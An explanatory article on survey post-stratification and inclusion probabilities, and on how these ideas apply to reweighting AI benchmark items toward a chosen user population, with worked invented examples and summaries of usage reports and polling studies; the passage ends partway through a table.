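# Post-stratification weighting in surveys and its use for reweighting AI benchmark items

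## How a benchmark score resembles a survey estimate

Post-stratification corrects a survey after the answers are in. Suppose a polling firm reached too many university graduates. It sorts its respondents by education, looks up how many people in the country have each level of education, and counts each graduate for less and everyone else for more, so that the sample's mix of education levels matches the country's. A respondent's weight is how much that respondent counts in the average.

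An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each made up of a prompt or task and a way of grading what the model does with it. The usual score is the plain average of the grades, often just the share of items the model got right. People use this score like a survey estimate, to describe a large population from data on a small part of it. For example, a company choosing a model for its staff wants to know how the model will handle the staff's requests, hardly any of which are in the benchmark. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also starts from the premise that a benchmark result is a noisy estimate of a quantity in a wider population.

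If the mix of items differs from the mix of requests, we could reweight the items as pollsters reweight respondents. How well this works depends on how closely a benchmark resembles a survey.

### Populations, frames and chances of selection

A survey starts from a target population, the full set of people or other units that the estimate should describe. In classical sampling theory this population is finite, with a definite number of identifiable members, so a census would in principle give the true answer.

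Reaching the members of a target population is harder than defining it. Statistics Canada's *Methodology of the Canadian Labour Force Survey* describes a typical case. The target population for most of this monthly survey's estimates is everyone in Canada aged 15 and over. No complete, current list of those people exists, so the agency selects dwellings and interviews the people who live in them. The sampling frame is the list or procedure a survey uses to find its units. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, points out that a frame can also be implicit, as when a telephone survey generates numbers at random without a list of phone owners. Frames miss people, which causes error even before anyone draws a sample. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in data from online platforms, follows survey textbooks in calling this coverage error.

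In a probability sample, units are selected from the frame at random, and the surveyor knows each unit's chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, which must be above zero. Statistics Canada's *Estimation* gives the example of a random sample of 25 students from a school of 100. Each student had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each student in the sample represents four. If 10 of the 25 applied to science programmes, the estimate for the school is 40.

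Surveys often give people unequal chances on purpose, for instance to hear from enough members of a small group. The standard remedy carries the names of Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts every sampled unit by one over its inclusion probability. An invented district shows the arithmetic:

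1. The district has 1,000 adults, 900 in the town and 100 in the villages.
2. The survey draws 90 townspeople at random (inclusion probability 1/10) and 50 villagers (1/2).
3. Each townsperson in the sample therefore counts for 10 people, and each villager for 2.
4. Of those sampled, 54 townspeople and 10 villagers take the bus to work: 54 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 560.
5. The estimate is 560/1,000 = 56%, whereas the plain average of the 140 answers is 64/140, or 46%.

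In symbols, with $N$ people in the population, a sample $S$, an answer $y_i$ and an inclusion probability $\pi_i$ for person $i$, the estimated mean is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This works because each villager appears in half of all possible samples and counts double in those samples. Averaged over all possible samples, every person in the district counts exactly once. This holds without any assumptions about who takes the bus. *Are probability surveys bound to disappear for the production of official statistics?* gives this freedom from modelling assumptions as the main reason official statistics have relied on probability surveys since Jerzy Neyman set out the theory in 1934.

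As a contrast, the same article describes the 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which collected more than two million replies and predicted that Alf Landon would comfortably beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won overwhelmingly. The replies came mainly from car owners, phone owners and the magazine's own subscribers. Nobody knew any voter's chance of being among them, so there was no $\pi_i$ to divide by, and the size of the sample did not help.

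### Grouping before collection or after it

The district survey above used stratified sampling, which splits the population into groups (strata) and then draws a set number of people from each. According to Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu in *An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification*, the surveyor must know how many units each stratum contains and be able to tell which stratum a unit belongs to before drawing it.

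Often the surveyor knows only the size of each group. Kolenikov notes that no general sampling frame in the United States records everyone's race, education and income, so a survey of the general public there cannot stratify on them, although surveys in some European countries with population registers could. In post-stratification, the surveyor instead asks respondents for these facts, sorts the respondents into groups afterwards, and adjusts the weights until each group's total matches the known population figure. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025), describes this as "the analysis of unstratified sample data as if they were stratified".

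Because post-stratification groups respondents after the survey, an analyst can group the same people one way for a question about income and another way for a question about health, an advantage that the post quotes from a 1979 paper by Holt and Smith. But group sizes are left to chance, so the sample may include only four villagers, where a stratified design could have required 50.

Someone using a finished benchmark is like a survey researcher whose sample has already been collected. The benchmark's author has set the number of items of each kind, perhaps without thinking about it. The user can still choose how to group the items and how much weight to give each one.

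### Items in the place of respondents

The parallel runs like this:

| Survey | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Item |
| Respondent's answer | Graded result of a model on that item |
| Target population | All the real requests the score should describe |
| Sampling frame | The exams, websites, older benchmarks or usage logs from which the authors took items |
| People who never answer | Requests that no benchmark author wrote down |

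The top row matches benchmark items with survey respondents, even though the model produces the answers. The population of interest consists of requests, and the benchmark holds a few of them, so the items play the role of the sample. The model is more like a question on the questionnaire, and running a second model on the same benchmark is like asking the same respondents a second question.

The bottom row fits least well. *Non-Response and Weighting*, a university course text, reports that for part of the 2020 exit poll in Pennsylvania, pollsters tried to contact 98,548 people from the voter file and completed 1,805 interviews, a response rate of 1.8%. That rate is very low, but the pollsters had the other 96,743 people on a list. Where such a list holds useful details, a surveyor can compare those who answered with those who did not and adjust for the difference. A benchmark author has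 no list of the requests that nobody thought of. Those requests resemble people missing from the sampling frame at least as much as people who refuse an interview.

What carries over well is the condition under which missing units do harm. The course text gives the bias from non-response as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{M}{N}\,(\bar{y}_r - \bar{y}_m),$$

where $M/N$ is the share of the population that does not respond, $\bar{y}_r$ is the average among those who do and $\bar{y}_m$ the average among those who do not. For a benchmark the missing share is practically 1, because almost no real request is in it. Everything then hangs on the bracket: does the model do better or worse on the requests that are absent than on the items that are present? The answer can differ from one model to the next. A benchmark without long documents flatters a model that loses its way in them and does no such favour to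 a model that copes.

### A plain average is already a weighting

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 items in three task groups, and two models that have attempted all of them.

| Task group | Items | Share of benchmark | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Questions about documents | 300 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Writing | 100 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
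| All items, plain average | 1,000 | 100% | 74% | 72% |

Model A leads by two points. Its 74% is a weighted average of the three group results, 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 50, in which coding counts six times as much as writing. The author may have written 600 coding items because a program can grade code cheaply, without ever deciding that coding matters six times as much.

Now suppose that one company's requests are 20% coding, 30% questions about documents and 50% writing. If we weight the categories by those shares instead of the benchmark's, model A scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 62% and model B scores 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 68%. This reverses the models' ranking, even though their results on each item are unchanged.

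More generally, let $n_g$ be the number of items in group $g$, $n$ the number in the whole benchmark, $\bar{y}_g$ the model's average in the group, and $P_g$ the group's share of the target population. Then

$$\text{plain score} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar{y}_g, \qquad \text{score for the target} = \sum_g P_g\,\bar{y}_g.$$

Anyone who reports the plain score as an answer to a question about real use is assuming that $P_g = n_g/n$, meaning that each group's share of real use equals its share of the benchmark items. The plain score therefore also depends on a choice of weights.

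There is a reasonable case for equal weights. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "super-population", an infinite and unseen stock of possible questions. The plain mean is then the natural estimate, and Miller derives standard errors for it, which was a real advance on reporting bare scores. But if the 1,000 items above are a random draw from the super-population, about 60% of it is coding. The error bar around 74% indicates how far the score might move with another 1,000 items of the same general mix, so it doesn't apply to a company where half the requests are for writing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, mentions a document from the US standards institute NIST that separates accuracy on the benchmark itself from "generalized" accuracy. The distinction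 is useful, but someone still has to specify what the model's accuracy should generalize to.

### Where benchmarks differ from surveys

The most serious difference is that people write or pick benchmark items, so the items have no inclusion probability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. It found that 43.3% of the benchmarks used new items written by hand and 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, with some overlap. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% used whatever datasets were readily available. Even random sampling draws from a task space that the benchmark's creators defined, which may be far from what users ask. The paper gives the example of a benchmark built on AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen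 for easy arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence of how a model handles larger ones.

AI evaluation has adopted survey sampling methods where real inclusion probabilities exist. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where someone has a large set of images but the budget to label only some of them. That person controls the draw and so knows each image's inclusion probability, which means the Horvitz-Thompson estimator applies directly. Stratifying the draw made accuracy estimates up to ten times as efficient as simple random sampling, though it brought no gain on some datasets. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) likewise treats the evaluation set as a finite population. These methods use a labelled subset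 to estimate results on the full test set. There are no known probabilities for generalising from the test set to what people ask of a model, unless the test set was itself a random draw from those requests.

A benchmark is therefore closer to the *Literary Digest* poll than to the Labour Force Survey. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* states that the analyst cannot correct the bias of such a sample from the sample alone and needs further information about the target population. Weighting has to link a benchmark's items to its target population, whereas in a good probability survey the sampling design already provides that link and weighting makes only small adjustments.

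Evaluators have an advantage over pollsters because a model cannot refuse to take part. It can decline a request, but the evaluator can grade that refusal like any other response. Evaluators create non-response when they discard refusals. Messing's safety analysis dropped three, leaving 141 responses from four models. A pollster who is short of young men may phone thousands more and still not get them. If 100 writing items are too few, the company in the example can draw 300 more writing requests at random from its own records, run both models on them and pay for the grading. Because the draw is random, the new items will have inclusion probabilities. An outside evaluator without access to such records is worse off, but can still write more items.

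The last difference concerns comparisons. Several models usually attempt the same items, so their results come in pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why this helps with an example about exams: a score of 60% against 50% is stronger evidence when both candidates sat the same paper than when they sat different papers of the same kind, because neither can have had the luck of an easier one. Miller gives the formula. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores and $r$ is the correlation between the models' results across items, then

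$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

In the invented benchmark, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the models had been tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.0 points. With the same items and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.4. Model A's two-point lead could still be due to chance. Such leads are common. A reanalysis with *evalci* of a public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

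Pairing also simplifies the weighting, because each item has the same weight for both models and an evaluator can weight the difference between their scores directly. Model A is 10 points ahead on coding and 10 points behind on each of the other two groups. The weighted differences add up to 6 − 3 − 1, a lead of 2 points, with the benchmark's shares, and to 2 − 3 − 5, a deficit of 6 points, with the company's shares.

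## Deciding which population the score should describe

The company in the invented example chose model B because half of its requests were for writing. It had first decided that the score should describe its own staff's requests rather than everything people ask of AI. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the benchmark, so it can't be calculated until someone chooses the target. Writing is 50% of the company's requests and 10% of the benchmark, so each writing item counts five times as much as in the plain average.

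Naming the target population before looking at any results is also safer. Model A leads on coding by as much as it trails elsewhere, so it wins only if coding counts for more than half of the target. Someone who knows this and already prefers model A can probably find a defensible population with that much coding.

"Our users' requests" is still too vague. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, define a target by its users, the product they use, the sessions that count and the period of measurement. The choice of sessions matters. In their data on coding assistants, 50.9% of sessions consisted of a single message, and the mix of tasks would have looked different if they had included sessions with fewer than three messages. The company might settle on every request that its staff typed into the chat assistant in October. It would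 still have to decide whether every request should count the same.

### Requests, people, hours or money

Suppose the company has 100 staff who send 3,000 requests a month. Sixty engineers send 10 coding requests each, 30 lawyers send 30 document questions each, and 10 people in communications send 150 writing requests each. Coding is then 20% of requests, document questions 30% and writing 50%, the shares used so far. Communications makes up a tenth of the staff but sends half of the requests.

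If every employee counts equally instead, the mix becomes 60% coding, 30% documents and 10% writing. This matches the benchmark's mix, so model A scores higher again. The company could also weight requests by the work time they represent or by the cost of a failure. Suppose a coding request represents an hour of work and a failure on it costs the company $50, while the figures are 20 minutes and $100 for a document question, and 12 minutes and $20 for a writing request.

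| What counts equally | Coding | Documents | Writing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each employee | 60% | 30% | 10% | 74% | 72% |
| Each request | 20% | 30% | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Each hour of work | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| Each dollar at risk | 20% | 60% | 20% | 68% | 74% |

All four rows describe the same staff in the same month. The request row estimates how often the model will succeed, and the employee row estimates how well it will serve the average member of staff. The company can use the last row to budget for failed requests. Each month, it would lose $150,000 if every request failed, and it can expect to lose $48,000 with model A or $39,000 with model B.

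One formula covers all of these. Give each request $j$ a size $s_j$. The share of group $g$ in the target is then

$$P_g = \frac{\sum_{j \in g} s_j}{\sum_{j} s_j}.$$

Setting $s_j = 1$ makes every request count equally. Setting $s_j = 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of requests that the same person sent, makes every person count equally, because the values of $s_j$ for each person's requests then add up to one. For hours, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), $s_j$ is the amount that the request involves. The formula only changes how much each group counts, so it assumes that a model does as well on a group's large requests as on its small ones. If model A does well on ten-minute coding jobs but fails at day-long ones, its score in the hours row will be too high.

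Real data shift in the same way when the unit changes. In work-related conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), building an app takes more than three times the tokens of the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth. Counted by tokens, one app therefore weighs as much as fifteen or more explanations. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of research use, but only 27.6% of researchers' time by Anthropic's estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Anthropic has also estimated the monetary value of tasks done with Claude Code, its coding agent, by comparing them with freelance job postings. The value of the typical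 task rose by about 25% in seven months, so a mix counted in money can shift even if people keep asking for the same things.

Research collections can also have heavy contributors like the communications team. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) started from a pool of 716 real coding sessions, and a random draw of 100 would have included about 31 from a single software project. The study instead took one session from each project in turn, with at most four per project, which gave 100 sessions from 41 projects. This moved the sample away from giving each session equal weight and towards giving each project equal weight.

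The percentage of people who ever ask about a subject cannot serve as that subject's weight, because the same person can be counted under several subjects. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers, classes 10.2% of conversations as mainly about health, while 49% of the people had at least one conversation that touched on it and 47% had at least one about politics. Many people are in both groups, and the percentages for all 28 subjects would add up to far more than 100. Setting $s_j = 1/m$ avoids this problem by dividing each person's single vote among that person's requests.

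Possible harm is the hardest unit to defend, because the size of each harm is a guess, and a large enough guess about one rare disaster can outweigh everything else in the average. Weighting by frequency has the opposite problem. Slinko and colleagues point out that a benchmark matched to observed use gives almost no weight to rare tasks, even those where an error would be serious, such as running commands that delete data or reviewing code for security flaws. They recommend testing such tasks separately, with enough items, and reporting the result next to the main score. That seems better than hiding a guess about harm in the weights.

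### AI users or all adults

Weighting to the wrong population can do more damage than not weighting at all, as *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) illustrates. Zou asked 1,999 American adults which AI assistants they use and for what. All came from the online panel Prolific and had used an assistant in the past month.

Survey researchers normally weight such a panel to census figures for all adults. But AI users tend to be younger and better educated than other adults. Weighting this sample to all adults would give more weight to its older and less educated members, until its mix of age and education matched a population that includes people who don't use AI. Those people would still be missing from the data, and they have no favourite assistant to report, so the result would describe neither AI users nor adults in general.

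So Zou built a target for AI users. Within each combination of age and education, the number of AI users is the number of adults, $N_g$, times the share of them who use AI, $r_g$. Zou took $N_g$ from census data and estimated $r_g$ from figures published by the Pew Research Center. Each group's share of the target is proportional to $N_g r_g$. As an invented example, suppose graduates are 40% of adults, and 60% of graduates use AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. Graduates would then make up 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%, of AI users.

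With the answers weighted to that target, ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of users and Gemini of 25%. Weighting the same answers to all adults gave 52% and 31%. Across the four results that Zou compared, switching to all adults moved the estimates by 3.6 points on average, while leaving the sample unweighted moved them by only 0.6. Nobody knows the true shares, so these differences show how much the choice of target matters but not which target is right. Zou justifies the target with the argument about non-users, which is hard to fault.

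A benchmark user could make the same mistake with employment figures. Computer and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of respondents in an Anthropic survey of Claude users, close to their share of Claude use, but only 4% of US employment. Weighting a benchmark by employment to describe present use would therefore give coding about a seventh of the weight it should have. But employment might be the right target for someone asking how much of the economy's work a model could do if everyone used it.

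### What the AI companies publish

An evaluator who wants to describe AI use in general, rather than one company's requests, needs figures on that use. The companies that run the assistants have the most complete records, and they publish summaries.

OpenAI's newest release, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), came out on 26 October and sorts consumers' work requests into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. In the same data, work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). Practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%, and coding help has fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). About one message in five seeks information, and that share has risen less than OpenAI's earlier data had suggested (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*,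 2026).

The 4.6% for coding is easy to misuse because the figures cover only the consumer plans, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) explains. They leave out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and schools, so they understate use at work. The breakdown by age covers only users who told OpenAI how old they are. Most of the series count messages, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts users when it compares languages, and assigns each user to the language of most of their messages.

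Anthropic last updated its Economic Index in June 2026. The report covers chat, Claude Code, an agent called Cowork, and software developers who connect to Claude directly through Anthropic. It leaves out developers who reach Claude through another firm and users of other assistants. In chat and Cowork, the most common results are explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work together make up about a sixth. This share is not comparable to ChatGPT's 4.6%, because OpenAI sorts messages by topic and Anthropic sorts conversations by what they produce.

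The period of measurement matters because usage varies from day to day. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each sampled seven days. The new report samples every day, which makes it a better basis for weights.

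Use also moves between products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding as migrating from the chat product to more automated work. In the chat figures alone, this shift could be mistaken for a loss of interest in coding with AI. The low share of coding in consumer ChatGPT could similarly be due to people coding in Codex, which those figures exclude.

Outsiders can't check any of these summaries against the underlying conversations, and the companies choose the categories. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) admits that such reports often answer the company's own questions. It describes a trial in which three outside groups designed studies that Anthropic ran on its data. It also notes that public datasets, the main alternative, lean towards casual use.

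### Conversations that people have shared

Rutgers University has an independent panel of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations, from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover the 65,689 adults among them and 3.4 million conversations. Because the researchers know which conversations belong to the same person, they can count people as well as conversations. The panel excludes people outside the United States and users of other assistants. It also excludes people who were unwilling to share their conversations, and they may have the most sensitive ones.

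The Rutgers figures also depend heavily on how the researchers define a category. The 10.2% for health counts only conversations that are mainly about health. In a second analysis, which counted any conversation involving health or emotional support, the share was 22%. Emotional support accounts for only a fifth of those conversations, so most of the difference must come from the classification method. An evaluator who took health's share from one analysis and sorted benchmark items by the rules of the other would be off by a factor of two.

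WildChat, an older public collection, contains about a million prompts from people who let researchers use what they typed in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The prompts date from April 2023 to May 2024, so none are from the past two and a half years.

Slinko and colleagues compared three of the public collections of coding sessions with data from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The JetBrains data contained 4,782 sessions, with roughly 14,000 user messages, from software engineers who used a coding agent in their everyday work. A language model sorted every message into one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, planning or explaining code. The researchers then classified samples of sessions from the public collections and the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, in the same way.

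New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but 44.8% of the engineers' messages (25.9% bug fixes and 18.9% new features). The other messages asked the assistant to explain, plan, review, run commands and do other work. The public collections differed from the JetBrains data and from one another. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and *SWE-chat* (2026) describe how researchers gathered two of these collections, and the methods partly explain the differences.

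| Collection | How sessions got into it | What stands out in the longer sessions |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | Everyday use of the firm's own tools | Bug fixes and new features lead, with a wide mix behind them |
| SpecStory | Researchers searched public code projects for saved chats | Closest to JetBrains, with more planning |
| SWE-chat | Developers opted in to public logging | Running commands and planning |
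| DataClaw | Users chose to share their logs | Running commands, in short messages |

The exact percentages are uncertain. When three language models classified the same 100 sessions, any two agreed on about 76% of labels, and nobody has checked the labels against human ones. Slinko and colleagues claim only that the mix depends on the source and that no source is the true one, and the differences are large enough to support that. They think an evaluator with no data of their own may use the closest public collection for now, if the evaluator says so.

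Datasets of real sessions can also overrepresent successful ones. SWE-chat records sessions through checkpoints attached to saved code, which leaves out many sessions that came to nothing, and the developers it covers are early adopters. *AgentLogs* (2026) tries to reduce this bias by recording public activity on GitHub's platform for cloud-based agents, where nobody has to opt in or save any code. It has more than 600,000 sessions, though none from private projects. Benchmarks made from real sessions are even more selective. *SWE-Together* (2026) kept 109 of 11,260 sessions because it needed public, fairly mature projects and results that a computer could test.

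A mismatch between a benchmark's mix of tasks and real use does not always change the score. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several messages to imitate how real users gradually reveal what they want. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but their success rates did not consistently rise or fall. The researchers also had to write new questions about the code, because the benchmark had none and weighting cannot make up for missing items.

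### How user prompts drift, and what it does to models

Writing made up 34% of consumer ChatGPT requests in July 2024 and makes up 21% now. Weights based on the older figure would not match current use, so Slinko and colleagues want every target to be dated.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English prompts in WildChat across 12 consecutive periods, as well as across user groups and places. It uses MAUVE, a measure of the similarity between two bodies of text that runs from 0 (very different) to 1 (alike). Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, prompts from different groups of users 0.61, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05. In the pairs of prompts that the researchers read, later ones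 tended to be longer and to give more exact instructions. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, so a count of messages can include one template hundreds of times.

To measure how the drift affected performance, they trained three fairly small models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of the same base model trained on prompts that matched the test. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models tested across user groups or places lost about 88% and won 1% or 2%. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in quality.

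Time by itself therefore had a modest effect. The amount of drift also predicted the losses poorly. Prompts differed more between periods than between user groups, but the losses between user groups were twice as high. This may be partly because the opponent in the time tests had also trained on the earlier periods, which made the two models more alike.

All of this concerns models with outdated training data. The harm from outdated benchmark weights depends instead on whether the models' relative strengths differ between the tasks that grew and the tasks that shrank. If coding doubled from 20% to 40% of the company's requests, model B's lead would shrink from 6 points to 2, and the company would still choose model B.

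### Weights that predict what users prefer

So far the target has been a population, and the weights have followed from its shares. Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, propose a different aim. They want a benchmark to rank models in the order that users would, and they accept whatever item weights bring that about. Their method, BenchAlign, has four steps:

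1. Collect many models' results on every item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, along with a ranking of those models by preference.
2. Start from random item weights and compute each model's weighted score.
3. Go through the pairs of models and adjust the weights to reduce a penalty, which is large when the preferred model has the lower score.
4. Use the finished weights to rank models that played no part in the first three steps.

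If users prefer model $i$ to model $j$, and the two have weighted scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the penalty is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

It comes to about 0.13 when the preferred model is 2 units ahead and about 2.13 when it is 2 units behind.

The researchers applied this to 4,576 models and 21,606 questions from a public leaderboard. Reward models, which are trained to predict how people or other AI systems would rate an answer, supplied the preferences for helpfulness and honesty, and no users took part. After training on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, BenchAlign put pairs of larger models in the right order 64% to 77% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Two existing methods that cut a benchmark down to its most informative items did so 49% to 62% of the time. When the researchers held out a random tenth of the models instead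 of the largest ones, BenchAlign ordered 81% to 86% of pairs correctly.

These are solid gains over the alternatives, but they depend on whose preferences one simulates. The 64% result and one of the results near 77% both concern helpfulness, each judged by a different reward model. The method also needs results from about 1,000 models to work well, many more than most companies will ever test.

BenchAlign gives an item a large weight if it separates the preferred models from the rest, even if no user ever asks for anything like it, whereas a population weight reflects how common that kind of request is. BenchAlign's weights can also be negative, so a right answer can lower a model's score. In the running example, Model B's 68% is an estimate that it will succeed on 68 of every 100 requests. A BenchAlign score doesn't estimate a success rate and is meaningful only in comparison with other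 models' scores.

Predicting preferences may be the better aim for a company that mainly wants to know which assistant its staff will like, since people can like or dislike an answer for reasons a right-or-wrong grade doesn't capture. The company would still have to choose a population, because preferences come from particular people reacting to particular prompts. In the experiments, the reward models judged answers to IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, so the requests of the "users" whose preferences BenchAlign learned to predict were the prompts in IFEval.

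## Choosing the characteristics to weight on

The company in the example has so far sorted its staff's requests by task. It could instead have sorted them by language, by length, or by whether they open with a greeting. Some of these choices would barely change the score, and others could make it less accurate.

### Related to selection and to results

Take the same symbols as before, with $\bar{y}$ for a model's plain score. The plain score then exceeds the score for the target by

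$$\sum_g \left(\frac{n_g}{n} - P_g\right)\left(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y}\right).$$

The first bracket is the group's share of the benchmark minus its share of the target. The second is the model's result on the group minus its result on the whole benchmark. If either is zero, the group contributes nothing. For model A, coding contributes 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points and writing contributes (−0.4) × (−24) = 9.6. Document questions make up 30% of both the benchmark and the target, so they contribute nothing. The total is 12 points, the difference between 74% and 62%.

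Weighting on a characteristic can therefore remove bias only if the characteristic is related both to which items got into the benchmark and to how well the model does on them. Suppose half of the staff's requests open with a greeting but only 20 of the 1,000 items do. If greetings don't affect the quality of the answers, weighting on them corrects no bias and makes those 20 items count for as much as the other 980 combined.

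Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out the survey version of this rule. They also looked at variance, meaning how much an estimate would change from one sample to the next. The table gives their conclusions. The numbers in brackets are the typical error (root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance) before and after weighting in their simulations, where about half of 400 sampled people responded and the true average was 26.4.

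| | Unrelated to the outcome | Related to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to who responds | Bias and variance stay the same (1.04 → 1.05) | Bias stays the same, variance falls (1.15 → 0.82) |
| Related to who responds | Bias stays the same, variance rises (1.07 → 1.66) | Bias and variance both fall (7.02 → 1.06) |

Variance falls in the right-hand column because weighting removes some of the chance variation in who gets sampled. If a sample happens to contain too many people from a high-scoring group, weighting brings the group back to its share of the population.

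Little and Vartivarian conclude that how well a characteristic predicts the outcome matters more than how well it predicts who responds. Weighting on a characteristic that predicts the outcome helps whether or not it also predicts who responds, while weighting on one that predicts only who responds does harm. They also warn that weighting can move an estimate further from the truth, as it did in one of the studies below.

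### Education in the 2016 polls

American polls tend to contain too many college graduates, because people with more education are more likely to answer surveys. This caused little error in 2012 because, as Courtney Kennedy explained in an interview with Pew Research Center, the most and least educated voters voted in roughly the same way (the bottom left of the table). In 2016, voters with more education were more likely to support Hillary Clinton (the bottom right). Many state polls still did not weight on education, and they overestimated her support.

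The University of New Hampshire's pollsters had their worst year ever. Their director told PolitiFact that they had not weighted on education because it "had never been an issue". When he added it after the election, "everything snapped back to being accurate". He already knew the result, so this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, but it fits the wider pattern.

Education was only part of the problem. In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues also found a late swing. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and those in Wisconsin favoured Donald Trump by nearly 30 points. Weighting could not have corrected for changes that happened after the interviews.

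Weighting on education alone might not have been enough either. In *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021) point to a shift among white voters without a college education, particularly in the Midwest, which a pollster could miss by weighting on race, education and region separately. But weighting on combinations of characteristics quickly produces too many cells. The eight characteristics they considered have 12,347 possible combinations, while their poll had 2,062 respondents, and the combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Finer cells make it more plausible that respondents resemble the other people in their cell, but leave fewer respondents in each.

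An evaluator could make the New Hampshire mistake with a new model. If last year's models did equally well on short and long documents, the evaluator could safely leave document length out of the weighting. A new model may do worse on long documents, so the evaluator has to check again whether length matters.

### Pew's test of characteristics and methods

People volunteer for opt-in online surveys, so their inclusion probabilities are unknown, as they are for benchmark items. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used such surveys to compare the effects of the choice of characteristics and the choice of statistical method. They surveyed more than 30,000 members of three commercial panels in the summer of 2016. The questionnaire included 24 questions also used in high-quality federal surveys, on subjects such as smoking, voting and home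 ownership, so that the estimates could be checked against the federal figures.

The researchers tried three main methods:

- Raking adjusts the weights to the population's shares on one characteristic after another, repeatedly, until all of them match.
- Matching starts from 1,500 people drawn at random from a detailed model of the population. It pairs each with the most similar respondent and discards the other respondents.
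- Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the survey, and gives larger weights to the kinds that are less likely.

They also combined the methods in four ways, and applied each method or combination to random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people. They weighted first on demographic characteristics (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region) and then on political ones as well (party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person is an evangelical Christian). Without weights, the estimates missed the reference figures by 8.4 percentage points on average. The table gives the average error after weighting. Where there is a range, the lower figure comes from the larger samples.

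| Method | Demographics only | Demographics and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 6.4–6.7 |
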